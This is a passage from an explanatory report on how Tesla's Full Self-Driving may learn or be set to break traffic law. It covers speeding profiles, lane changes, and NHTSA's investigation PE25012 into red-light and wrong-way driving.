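If labelers ignored the sign while grading, the car could also copy the violation directly. Labelers would accept clips of illegal turns as readily as any others, so the 20% of drivers who disobeyed the sign would stay in the training set. Labelers looking for five-star driving might also mark down drivers who obeyed the sign, because waiting at a red light with a clear gap in traffic would look hesitant. The training set would then contain a larger share of illegal turns than the road does.

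None of this would teach the car to ignore signs in general. A network can learn to turn right against one type of sign and still wait at a red light before going straight.

### Choosing clips by machine

Tesla now has far more video than people could grade. In his February 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy put the fleet's potential output at 500 years of driving every day. Watching one day's output, about 4.4 million hours, at normal speed would take nearly 600,000 labelers working seven and a half hours each. Most of the footage is uneventful highway driving, so Tesla identifies the interesting parts first and collects only those.

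In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy named three ways Tesla can find driving data to learn from. It can set explicit triggers, run small networks that look for specific scenarios, or compare what the driving network predicted with what actually happened. He said these methods extract data of the right amount, kind and quality, but his examples were of rare events, such as a school bus or fire engine setting off a trigger, not of lawful driving.

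Comparing the network's predictions with what drivers do could flag both good and bad driving. It would flag a full stop at an empty stop sign if the network had predicted that the driver would roll through, but it would also flag a violation if the network had predicted a stop and the driver sped through. Tesla still needs a way to tell the good examples from the bad, and Elluswamy did not explain how it does this.

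In the June 2026 talk, he said that people at the extreme are dangerous drivers who do horrible things for no good reason, "maybe for fun", and that FSD would not put its passengers in such a situation. But he skipped the details of how Tesla mines its data, saying he did not want to bore the audience.

Tesla also trains a simulator, a network that takes recent video and a driver's actions and generates the video the cameras would record next. Elluswamy said in 2025 that any kind of driving is good enough for training it. A clip of someone running a red light can teach the simulator what happens at an intersection without teaching the driving network to run the light.

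### Professional demonstrations

Tesla also pays people to produce good examples. In its evidence for European approval, Tesla describes "Golden Manual" data collection, in which trained operators drive by hand to supply high-quality training data. They had driven 1,953,566 miles in Europe, about twice as far as Tesla's engineering cars had driven there on FSD. By comparison, European owners drove about 8.9 billion miles by hand in 2025 in Teslas with active safety features, more than 4,000 times as far as the trained operators.

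The operators' driving may still be enough to change how the car behaves at stop signs. They drove about 700,000 miles on city streets and local roads. On Tesla's fixed test routes in European cities, the car met a stop sign about once every five miles. At that rate, the operators would have met about 130,000 stop signs. The true number may be lower, because Tesla packed those routes with difficult situations. But if the operators stopped fully each time, even half as many would be a large supply of lawful examples. Tesla could train on them without the extreme weights it would need for ordinary drivers' rare full stops.

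Tesla does not say what instructions the operators had. "High-quality" could mean strictly legal or smooth and confident, and the five-star standard has the same ambiguity. All the miles were driven in Europe, and Tesla does not say in its document whether it collected similar data in the United States.

### Rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning gives Tesla another way to correct habits the network picked up from people. In February 2026, Elluswamy told an audience member that Tesla gives rewards or penalties for collisions in its simulator, and that either a model or an explicit check can detect a collision. In his 2025 talk, he described letting the car drive in simulation and verifying that it hit nothing for a very long time. He did not mention a penalty for breaking traffic law in either talk.

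A collision penalty discourages some violations much more than others. A simulated car that runs a red light on a busy street will sometimes hit something and lose reward, but one that rolls through an empty all-way stop almost never will. Such training commonly also rewards progress along the route. Tesla has not confirmed that it does this, but if it does, a rolling stop would get slightly more reward than a full stop.

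Tesla's release notes for FSD version 14.3, from April 2026, come closest to describing training on traffic law. *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, from Electrek, reprints them in full. Tesla wrote that it had upgraded the reinforcement learning stage and improved the handling of traffic lights at complex intersections, including stopping for yellow lights, by training on hard examples from the fleet. To learn from such examples, the network needs some measure of a good result, which could be a penalty for crossing the line on red, but could also be a penalty for crashing or a score for matching what a careful driver did.

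In the notes, Tesla mentions added rewards only for "proactive safety", in an item about small animals. It also wrote that it had reduced "minor tailgating behaviors", but didn't say whether it had changed the reward, the clips or something else. The August 2026 notes for version 14.3.8, listed in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), repeat the sentence about reinforcement learning word for word.

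Tesla has therefore not disclosed most of what would show how it treats illegal driving. Apart from what labelers have told Business Insider and, in 2026, Reuters, little is known about the grading instructions, including whether a labeler can mark a clip as illegal and whether that excludes it. Tesla also has not said what share of clips it rejects, how much of the selection people still do, or whether a simulated car loses any reward for running a red light without hitting anything.

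## Speeding and aggressive lane changes

Tesla tells owners that FSD may speed. In its notes for version 14.1.4, reprinted in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), Tesla wrote that the speed FSD chooses "may differ from the speed limit" and that the driver is responsible for it. A car may exceed the limit because it is matching the traffic around it or imitating the drivers in its training recordings. Its owner may have picked a fast profile. Tesla may also know that the car speeds in such places and not have corrected it. All of these can be true on the same drive, and a car can also speed only because it misread the limit.

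### How often Americans speed

In the summer of 2015, NHTSA measured traffic at about 720 sites around the country, using radar on limited-access highways such as freeways and sensors on the road surface elsewhere. NHTSA's *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018) gives these shares of vehicles over the limit:

| Road type | By any amount | By more than 5 mph | By more than 10 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
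| Limited-access highways | 70.1% | 44.9% | 20.3% |
| Major arterials | 58.7% | 36.2% | 18.1% |
| Minor arterials and collectors | 60.3% | 36.7% | 18.6% |

Drivers went about as fast without pressure from other cars. NHTSA also separately measured vehicles more than five seconds behind the one in front, whose drivers were fairly free to choose a speed. Their average speed was within 1.5 mph of the average for all traffic.

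These measurements are more than ten years old, but newer survey answers are consistent with them. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,699 licensed drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Roughly half said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the previous 30 days. Because this figure counts people rather than trips, the share of cars going that fast at any moment could be much smaller. Speeding drew the least social disapproval of the risky behaviors in the survey. Many drivers consider 10 mph over acceptable, according to AAA Western and Central New York's *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal*.

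Lawful speed should still be much easier to teach than a full stop. On highways, 29.9% of vehicles kept to the limit. By the weighting formula from the stop-sign case, each lawful clip would have to count about 45 times for the network to obey the limit 95% of the time. If only 0.5% of clips showed a full stop, each of those would have to count about 3,800 times. Tesla may not need weights at all, because a programmer can cap the car's speed at the limit, provided the car knows what the limit is.

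### From an offset to a profile

Owners of early FSD versions could set how far the car might exceed the speed limit, either as a fixed number of miles per hour or as a percentage. Tesla removed the fixed option as part of the 2023 recall, according to its *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*. The document gives no reason, but a fixed offset is riskier on slow streets. If an owner chose 15 mph over for a 65 mph freeway, the car would also do 40 in a 25 mph zone. An offset of 20% gives 78 mph on the freeway and only 30 in the slow zone. Tesla also made the car start slowing earlier for the speed-limit signs it detected, and added a warning glow behind the speed-limit icon when the set speed was more than 50% above the limit.

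The owner's maximum speed then mattered less with each redesign. Armstrong, in *Tesla FSD Beta v12 Adds New Automatic Speed Setting*, reports that version 11.4.7 could exceed that maximum to keep up with other cars, while the screen displayed "Maintaining speed for traffic flow". Version 12 added an optional automatic setting that made the car drive at the speed "that it determines is most natural", taking into account the road type, traffic, conditions, speed limit and chosen profile.

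InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reports that the profiles began in version 10.3 as Chill, Average and Assertive, and controlled behaviors including rolling stops. Tesla renamed them Chill, Standard and Hurry in version 12.5.6 and added a "Max Speed Offset" setting, as Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6* shows. Speed profiles worked only on highways until version 12.5.6.2 extended them to any road with a limit of 50 mph or higher, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD update makes speed profiles available on more roads*.

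By April 2025, when version 13 was current, the owner had two controls, the offset and the profile. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, described the offset in that month's edition as the percentage by which FSD could exceed the detected speed limit if necessary to match the flow of traffic. The offset set the maximum speed, and the profile influenced how briskly the car drove below it.

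Version 14 took the ceiling away in October 2025. The scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which had adjusted the maximum speed, now steps through five profiles. Tesla wrote in the release notes that "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed". The August 2026 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes them as follows:

| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
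| Sloth | At or below the speed limit | Not described |
| Chill | Drives in slower lanes | Minimal |
| Standard | "Normal" speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than in Hurry |

According to the release notes, the car chooses lanes more conservatively in Sloth than in Chill. Tesla gives no following distance for any profile, and owners cannot learn from the manual whether Mad Max follows more closely than Sloth.

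Sloth is also the default, whereas in April 2025 the default was Standard. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported the change in January and suggested that it would reassure people alarmed by a car that speeds soon after they switch on FSD. Owners who want to obey the limit can therefore use Sloth, but no setting lets them choose exactly 5 mph over.

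The profile names are a poor guide to actual speeds because Tesla keeps adjusting the profiles. A Teslarati tester found that Hurry in version 14.2.1 would not go more than 10 mph over the limit on freeways, and complained that it held up traffic. Tesla loosened that cap in the next release the site tested. In January 2026, the site posted a clip of a car in Mad Max driving 32 mph in a 35 mph zone while the traffic ahead pulled away.

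### Mad Max and the regulator

The Mad Max profile arrived with version 14.1.2, which owners began receiving on October 16, 2025 (SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*). Drivers soon reported on social media that cars using it exceeded speed limits. On October 24, Shepardson (2025) reported that NHTSA said it was "in contact with the manufacturer to gather additional information" about the profile, and that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) includes the same statement.

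This inquiry was a step short of the preliminary evaluation NHTSA had opened earlier that month into red-light and wrong-way driving. The agency's reminder about responsibility fits Mad Max better than it fits most FSD violations, because the driver has to select the profile.

### Keeping up with traffic

Tesla's manuals and release notes leave little doubt that FSD speeds partly to keep up with other cars. In 2025, Tesla said the offset was meant to match the flow of traffic, and its current definition of Standard includes doing so. Version 11.4.7 already matched traffic before Tesla moved to end-to-end imitation, so the behavior, like the first rolling stops, was originally built in by Tesla rather than learned from recordings.

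If Full Self-Driving speeds only to match nearby cars, it should slow to the limit on an empty road. It should keep speeding there if it copied the human drivers it learned from, because people drive about as fast with open road ahead as they do in traffic. Comparing its speed on empty roads and in traffic would help to separate these explanations, but Tesla has not published such a comparison.

Human speeding may also influence FSD through the "historical data from other Tesla vehicles" that Tesla lists among the things FSD uses to decide how fast to drive. If this means the usual speed of Teslas on each stretch of road, the car will tend to speed wherever Tesla owners do, even if its training clips show only lawful driving. The data might also include Teslas that were driving on FSD, in which case the software's past speeding would influence how fast it drives later.

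Imitation explains modest speeding better than extreme speeding. A network that reproduced the proportions in NHTSA's survey would drive more than 10 mph over the limit on about a fifth of highway drives, but it would not routinely go 25 over. The faster profiles could still involve copying, depending on how Tesla made them. Engineers might have trained each profile on a different group of drivers, so that Mad Max imitates the fastest, or they might raise the target speed after the network has chosen one. The owner's choice of profile affects the speed in both cases, but the speeding would be copied from human drivers only in the first.

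### A ticket in the Standard profile

Choosing a fast profile cannot be the whole explanation. In 2026, Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, got a speeding ticket in Quebec when FSD reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone (about 48 mph in a 31 mph zone), less than two minutes after he turned it on. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*, the car was in the Standard profile. The dashcam video shows that FSD was active and that nobody was pressing the accelerator, but it does not show the profile, which is known only from Lambert's account.

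Lambert thinks an automated car should be able to exceed the speed limit within reason, as people do, but objects to the missing speed offset. Lambert used to set it to 15 km/h, which would have held the car to about 65 km/h on that road.

Why the car drove at 78 is less clear. Lambert knows other owners who have the same problem on the same road, which suggests that the cause is something about that road rather than one car. The car may have had the wrong speed limit for that stretch. The road may also look as if it has a higher limit. In that case, human drivers probably speed there too, and FSD could have learned the speed from them through its training clips or Tesla's historical data. Roadside measurements of human drivers' speeds would help decide between these explanations, but the article has none.

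Complaints that FSD gets speed limits wrong are common enough to take seriously. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to a report that a Belgian safety group found Tesla's system often misreads speed limits. An Australian owner quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* gave incorrect speed zones as the main reason for switching FSD off. A car that speeds because it has misread the limit is making a system error, even if a human driver in the next lane is deliberately speeding at the same rate.

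Owners have asked Tesla to bring back the old maximum speed control. Elluswamy replied on August 3, 2026 that "max speed control is an anti pattern" and that Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences". An anti-pattern is programmers' slang for a design that looks helpful but causes trouble. With such learning, an owner who presses the accelerator whenever the car settles at the limit would be expressing a preference and might also be teaching the car to speed.

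### What the labelers saw

In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on interviews with nine former Tesla labelers and a former self-driving engineer (reprinted in full in Carrier Management, 2026). Five of the former employees said that clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated it as a low-priority problem. One said labelers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced Mad Max mode. Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

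Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Reuters did not see the videos, so the speeds come from the workers' memories. Labelers also saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, and Tesla may have picked those clips because something had gone wrong. "Regularly" therefore describes how often speeding came up in the labelers' work and can't be used to estimate how often FSD speeds on the road. The cars going 20 to 30 mph over the limit may well have been using Mad Max, but the timing does not prove it. The car doing 60 in a 25 mph zone is harder to attribute to any profile, or to copying human drivers, because few people drive at more than twice the limit. FSD may have had the wrong speed limit for that road.

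The interviews help explain how a known fault could persist. Four former employees said that Tesla's leaders often started labeling projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. Ordinary speeding seldom makes the news. It also has little effect on the number of miles between interventions, unless drivers take over because they fear a ticket.

Tesla designed the car to speed modestly, so the labelers' testimony is hardly needed to show that the company knew about it. Tesla built a control for exceeding the limit, replaced it with profiles, and told owners that some were faster than others. The testimony matters more for the extreme cases, which no manual or release note describes. The evidence for those cases is several people's recollections, without a video or a count.

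Tesla can limit the excess when it wants to, as its changes in Europe show. On November 3, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, said it had approved changes Tesla had requested. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that FSD in Europe will now exceed the limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. On a 50 km/h street, that lowers FSD's maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55. Lambert's 78 would have exceeded even the old European margin.

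Tesla made its request after months of criticism. In a letter of April 30, Sweden's transport administration proposed voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla switched off the function that allows speeding (trend.at's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026)). In September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the function was unlawful and asked the EU to reject it. Member states may vote on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The 10% margin is a setting, since a change in the training recordings could hardly have produced such a round figure. Tesla could presumably choose a different margin for American roads.

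### School zones without an owner

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that these cars exceed posted speed limits in active school zones, and on October 9 it opened a file to evaluate the claim. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the petition covers 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year. The agency counts four reports, with no crashes or injuries. Three are social media videos linked in the petition. The fourth may be the petition itself, since NHTSA logged it under a separate number.

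The file contains an allegation but no finding. NHTSA must grant or deny the petition within 120 days of receiving it, which means by about January 21, 2027, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). If the agency grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation. It had not announced a decision by early December. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

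Lambert doubts that 1,000 robotaxis were on the road. As recently as June, volunteers who track the cars had counted only a few dozen active ones in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Lambert suspects that NHTSA used the number of cars Tesla had registered for the service in Texas.

Although this case is small, an owner's choice of Hurry or Mad Max can't explain any speeding, as it might in all the others, because no owner is driving. NHTSA usually says that the human behind the wheel is responsible, but these cars have no human driver, and a Cybercab doesn't even have a steering wheel or pedals. If the videos show what the petitioner alleges, the speed came from Tesla's software, its settings or its maps. NHTSA had already contacted Tesla in June 2025, soon after the service began in Austin, about online videos that included one of a robotaxi speeding (Shepardson, in *US safety agency contacts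 Tesla on robotaxi issues seen in online videos*).

Copying human drivers is a weaker explanation for speeding in a school zone than on a freeway. In the AAA Foundation's survey, 88% of drivers said they commonly see others obey school-zone limits, while 86% said they see others drive too fast on residential roads. These are impressions, not measured speeds, but they suggest that many people who speed elsewhere slow down near a school.

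A network could learn to speed there even if all of them did. Many school-zone limits apply only at certain hours or while a light flashes. Suppose that everyone drives at 20 mph when the zone is active and at 35 mph otherwise, and that 15% of the clips come from active hours. A network that overlooks the light and predicts a single average speed will settle on

0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 35 = 32.75 mph

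The car would then pass the school at nearly 33 mph in a 20 mph zone, even though no driver in its recordings broke the law. This would be the same kind of system error as missing a "No Turn on Red" sign. Investigators could not tell from the videos alone whether the car had made this error, copied a violation, or applied a deliberate margin above the limit. They would need to know what speed limit the system was using.

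### Merging and cutting in

There is less evidence about aggressive lane changes. The clearest official record is the 2023 recall, which covered cars that left certain turn-only lanes to continue straight. Tesla's remedy still let the car leave the turn lane, but treated the maneuver as a lane change and used the turn signal. Like the other behaviors in that recall, this one predates end-to-end imitation.

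Most later accounts concern Mad Max. Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode* mentions reports of cars overtaking aggressively and weaving through traffic. MotorBiscuit quotes a driver, Nic Cruze Patane, who wrote that FSD "weaves through traffic at an incredible pace" while staying smooth, and recommended the profile to anyone running late. Tesla reposted the praise. The post gives no speeds or gaps, so it does not show whether the car cut anyone off or broke a law, but Tesla probably did not consider weaving a fault if it used the description as advertising.

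In the AAA Foundation's survey, 81% of drivers said they see aggressive driving, such as weaving or close passing, in their neighborhoods. Some of it must be in the video that Tesla's cars record. Labelers would probably reject more of it than of ordinary speeding, because 90% of the drivers surveyed considered aggressive driving very or extremely dangerous and far fewer said the same of speeding.

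No published evidence connects a particular FSD merge to what people did in the recordings. Establishing that connection would require comparing the gaps FSD accepts in each profile with those human drivers accept at the same ramps. Tesla has the data to do this. The profile is the better-documented cause, since Tesla states that FSD changes lanes more often in Hurry and Mad Max. FSD also starts lane changes without requiring the driver to confirm them.

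Tesla has compared highway lane changes by FSD with those by manually driven Teslas as part of its evidence for European approval, and reports a better safety record for FSD. The comparison does not measure courtesy. A car can squeeze into a small gap and force the driver behind to brake without causing a crash.

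## The federal investigation of red lights and wrong-way driving

PE25012, NHTSA's investigation of FSD running red lights and driving against traffic, is much larger than its inquiries into Mad Max and school zones. The agency opened this preliminary evaluation on October 7, 2025, and announced it two days later. It covers every Tesla that has ever had FSD (Supervised) or FSD (Beta), an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The investigation began with 58 reports: 44 owner complaints, 11 crash reports that Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order, and three media reports. They included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people and killed no one.

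### What the reports describe

NHTSA sorted most of the reports into three types:

| Type of violation | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Opposing lanes and wrong-way turns | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong use of turn lanes | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Whole file | 44 | 11 | 3 |

NHTSA warns that the counts overlap because some complainants alleged more than one kind of failure. The first three rows add up to 58, the total in the file, only by coincidence. The complaints add up to 42, so at least two of the 44 fit none of the three types. The crash reports add up to 12 and the media reports to four, so NHTSA must have counted at least one of each twice.

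Some of the owners who made the 18 red-light complaints may have reported only that the car didn't stop fully or that its screen showed the wrong signal, not that it drove through a red light. Some also said that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. In each of the six crash reports, a Tesla on FSD entered the intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured someone. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely before setting off on red.

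In the opposing-lane reports, cars entered the oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn into a road the wrong way despite the signs. In the turn-lane reports, cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for through traffic. Going straight from a turn-only lane resembles one of the behaviors in the 2023 recall.

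NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists reference numbers for the 44 complaints, which the public can use to look them up on the agency's website. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, a Chinese-language news report from October 2025, paraphrases a complaint that FSD failed to recognize traffic signals correctly or stop fully at red lights. The complainant added that Tesla had neither fixed the problem nor admitted it. NHTSA cites three media reports: a MotorTrend long-term review of a 2023 Model Y, a Business Insider comparison of Tesla with Waymo, and a Forbes test drive.

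### What the counts leave out

The number of reports is a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), Tesla said FSD had driven more than 10 billion miles by May 2026. Even if it had driven only half of that by December 2025, when NHTSA had 80 reports, the agency would have received about one report for every 62 million miles. But in Tesla's European tests, the car failed about one traffic-light test in 40. Most owners whose car makes such a mistake presumably brake, drive on and never report it.

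Tesla is required to file crash reports, so they should be more complete. But according to AP's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes*, NHTSA was also investigating why many had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a problem with data collection.

PE25012 listed no deaths, although the fatal stop-sign crash in Buena Vista happened three months before NHTSA opened it. The file therefore cannot have included that crash, perhaps because the car may have been on Autopilot. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash, on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey. Tesla again reported that driver assistance was engaged and redacted its report. NHTSA has not publicly linked either crash to PE25012.

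A driver's statement that FSD was on does not establish that FSD caused a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor. That crash is not known to be part of PE25012, but owners' complaints could contain the same kind of mistake, and NHTSA needs the cars' data to check them.

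### The intersection in Joppa

Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Before opening the investigation, NHTSA looked into them with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". Sina goes further, reporting that the joint work confirmed the problem could be reproduced.

Several reports of cars running red lights at the same intersection suggest that something about the place regularly causes problems for FSD, whereas a single report could come from a driver's error or unusual glare. Investigators can also return there to run tests. NHTSA does not give the number of incidents in Joppa, their dates, or how many ended in a crash.

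By October 2025, NHTSA understood that Tesla had acted to fix the problem at this intersection. How much this helps drivers elsewhere depends on what Tesla changed, which the agency does not explain. A correction to the map of Joppa would not help at other intersections. A change to the neural network might also help at intersections with a similar layout, but that would need testing.

### Whether the driver has time to react

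The driver of a car with a Level 2 system is supposed to notice and correct the system's mistakes, so a traffic violation is not automatically a defect. NHTSA is asking whether drivers have a real chance to correct FSD's mistakes. The agency says some of FSD's maneuvers may "forestall the driver's supervision" when they are unexpected.

A rough calculation shows how little time there may be. Suppose that a car waiting at a red light sets off with acceleration a, and that the driver brakes t seconds later with deceleration b. The car stops after a distance of

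d = ½at² + (at)² / 2b

Suppose the car accelerates at a = 6.5 feet per second squared, a fairly gentle start, and brakes firmly at b = 20. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops the car after about 10 feet, while one who takes 2.5 seconds stops it after about 27. If the nearest lane of cross traffic begins 15 feet away, the first driver has probably crossed the stop line but stops safely short of that lane, and the second ends up in the path of traffic. The slower reaction is plausible because few people stopped at a red light are ready to brake.

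A move into the opposing lane can leave even less room. Two cars approaching each other, each driving at 40 mph, close the gap at 117 feet per second, or 176 feet during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. NHTSA wrote that some of the cars appeared to move into an opposing lane with little notice or opportunity for the driver to intervene.

NHTSA is also examining FSD's warnings and on-screen display, since warnings could give drivers more time to react. An alert could prompt the driver to brake if the car is about to go even though the screen correctly shows a red light. A display that shows green when the light is red could mislead a driver who glances at it.

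The reports do not show whether drivers have enough time to intervene. Only three of the 44 complaints involved a crash, so in the rest the driver presumably intervened or no other traffic was in the way. Tesla could argue that supervision usually works. In all 11 crash reports, supervision failed to prevent a collision, but the reports do not establish whether an attentive driver could have done better, since distraction and too little time to respond can lead to the same crash.

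Rolling stops don't fit this theory well. A driver whose car habitually rolls through stop signs can expect it to happen and brake or switch FSD off.

### The December letter

When NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information on December 3, 2025, it had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The 62 complaints include all 44 from the first list. The other 18 have higher reference numbers, so owners probably filed them after NHTSA had drawn up that list, and news of the investigation may have prompted some of them. The rise from 58 reports to 80 in eight weeks is therefore not good evidence that FSD was getting worse.

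NHTSA also defined the alleged defect more broadly than its October focus on surprise. FSD could meet the definition by responding to a signal, sign or lane marking in a way that may break the law, or by failing to give the driver adequate warning. A violation could therefore qualify even if the driver had plenty of time to stop it. This definition determines what Tesla must report, but to order a recall NHTSA would still have to show an unreasonable risk to safety.

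The definition includes railroad crossings alongside red lights, opposing lanes and wrong lane use. In October, NHTSA had mentioned crossings only as a place where similar behavior might arise. Xinhua reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal and others had urged the agency in September to investigate, citing a growing number of near-collisions. Sina reports that in June 2025 a Tesla on FSD drove onto railroad tracks in Pennsylvania. The driver and passengers got out, and a freight train hit the car a few minutes later.

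NHTSA made eleven requests. Tesla later obtained extensions for all but the first:

| Request | What Tesla had to provide | Last published due date, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of the cars, with their hardware and software versions | January 19 |
| 2 | Monthly miles and days of use, with FSD on and off | February 23 |
| 3 | Numbers of complaints, crashes, claims and lawsuits | February 23 |
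| 4 | Details of each incident, with vehicle data and video | March 9 |
| 5 | Explanations and timelines of crashes | April 17 |
| 6 | Each car's history of FSD use before the incident | February 23 |
| 7 | The warnings FSD gives when it may be breaking a law | February 23 |
| 8 | Tesla's tests and analyses of the problem | April 13 |
| 9 | Changes Tesla has made or is planning | April 13 |
| 10 | How the system works, including its use of maps | February 23 |
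| 11 | Tesla's own assessment of the causes and risks | February 23 |

The second request would let NHTSA calculate the number of incidents per mile driven on FSD, which it cannot do from complaints alone. The sixth could show whether incidents happen mostly to new users or also to people who have driven thousands of miles with the software.

The fifth request most directly addresses whether drivers have time to react. NHTSA wants a timeline from 30 seconds before the first violation to the end of the incident. It should include how FSD classified the signal, whether that was correct, and whether it conflicted with the map. Tesla must also list the car's planned actions, what it displayed, and how the driver used the steering, brake and accelerator, then judge whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

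The ninth request requires Tesla to describe each relevant software change and state whether it intends to file a recall for it. If it does not, it must give its technical or legal reasons. The Joppa fix appears to fall within this request, so a full answer should explain what Tesla changed there and why it did or did not consider a recall necessary.

NHTSA does not mention training data or imitation in any of its eleven requests. It does not ask which clips the network learned from, how labelers graded them, or whether reinforcement learning penalizes a car for running a red light. The omission is understandable because the agency can judge the risk without knowing how the cars learned to drive.

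Tesla might still have to discuss training in its answers. If it corrected a fault by removing illegal driving from the training set, a full account of its changes would include that. NHTSA also asks for the "causal or contributory factor(s)" and the "failure mechanism(s)", but Tesla could answer that the network misclassified a signal and not explain what in its training led to the mistake. The agency did not ask how human drivers behave at the same intersections, which would help show whether FSD had copied them.

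According to Sina, investigators suspected that the system had made a wrong decision rather than failed to see the signal, because some cars stopped before running the light. NHTSA drew no such conclusion when it opened the investigation or in its December letter.

### Tesla asks for more time

Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. On January 12, Tesla asked for five more weeks to answer ten of the eleven requests, and NHTSA agreed three days later. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said that two weeks of the original period had overlapped with holidays. It was also preparing answers to two other large NHTSA requests due in January and early February.

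Finding the incidents was slow too. Tesla had searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, and staff still had 8,313 results to read. At about 300 a day, this would take 28 working days. Tesla told NHTSA that the search returned many unrelated records, so 8,313 is not a count of violations.

Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week for requests 4 to 6 once it had identified the relevant ones. At that rate, even the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks if each described a separate incident. Tesla therefore told the agency in January that it expected to ask for a second extension.

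On February 20, NHTSA gave Tesla until March 9 to answer request 4. Tesla expected to finish its list of incidents that day. It then had to find the related vehicle data and video and convert them into readable files.

On March 4, NHTSA extended the deadline for requests 8 and 9 to April 13. NHTSA and Tesla had also agreed to limit these answers to FSD (Supervised), so Tesla did not have to disclose its tests of or changes to FSD (Beta), including the versions that drove by hand-written rules. The limit keeps the answers closer to the software owners use now, but makes it harder for NHTSA to compare how the rule-based and newer designs handled red lights.

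The next extension, on March 20, divided request 5 into stages. Tesla agreed with NHTSA to provide data on the incidents by March 27 and written accounts of those without data by April 3. Supporting data would follow by April 10, and further explanations, if necessary, by April 17. NHTSA may therefore have only Tesla's written account of some incidents.

If a manufacturer does not answer such a request fully and on time, NHTSA can seek a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The extensions protected Tesla from a penalty for missing the original deadline, provided it met the new ones.

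### Where the case stands

The investigation appears to have still been a preliminary evaluation in early December 2026. Sina reported on September 2 that it was at that stage and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall, and no upgrade, closure or recall has been reported since. NHTSA had opened the investigation nearly 14 months earlier, and its target for completing a preliminary evaluation is eight months.

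Tesla's answers do not appear to be public either. The company can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, although it must then supply a redacted version for release. NHTSA could therefore have had the answers since April without outsiders learning what Tesla thinks caused the violations.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a different FSD investigation to an engineering analysis. That investigation covers 3.2 million cars and examines how FSD handles poor visibility, such as fog and glare. Electrek lists it separately from PE25012 and from the inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting. NHTSA opened the visibility investigation on October 17, 2024, so it took 17 months to reach this second stage. At that point it included nine crashes, one of them fatal, fewer than the 14 that PE25012 started with.

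A long preliminary evaluation can end without a recall. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed another Tesla investigation in July 2026, about four years after opening it, because it found little demonstrated hazard. NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall over the red-light and wrong-way violations, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Tesla could recall the cars sooner, as it did over rolling stops.

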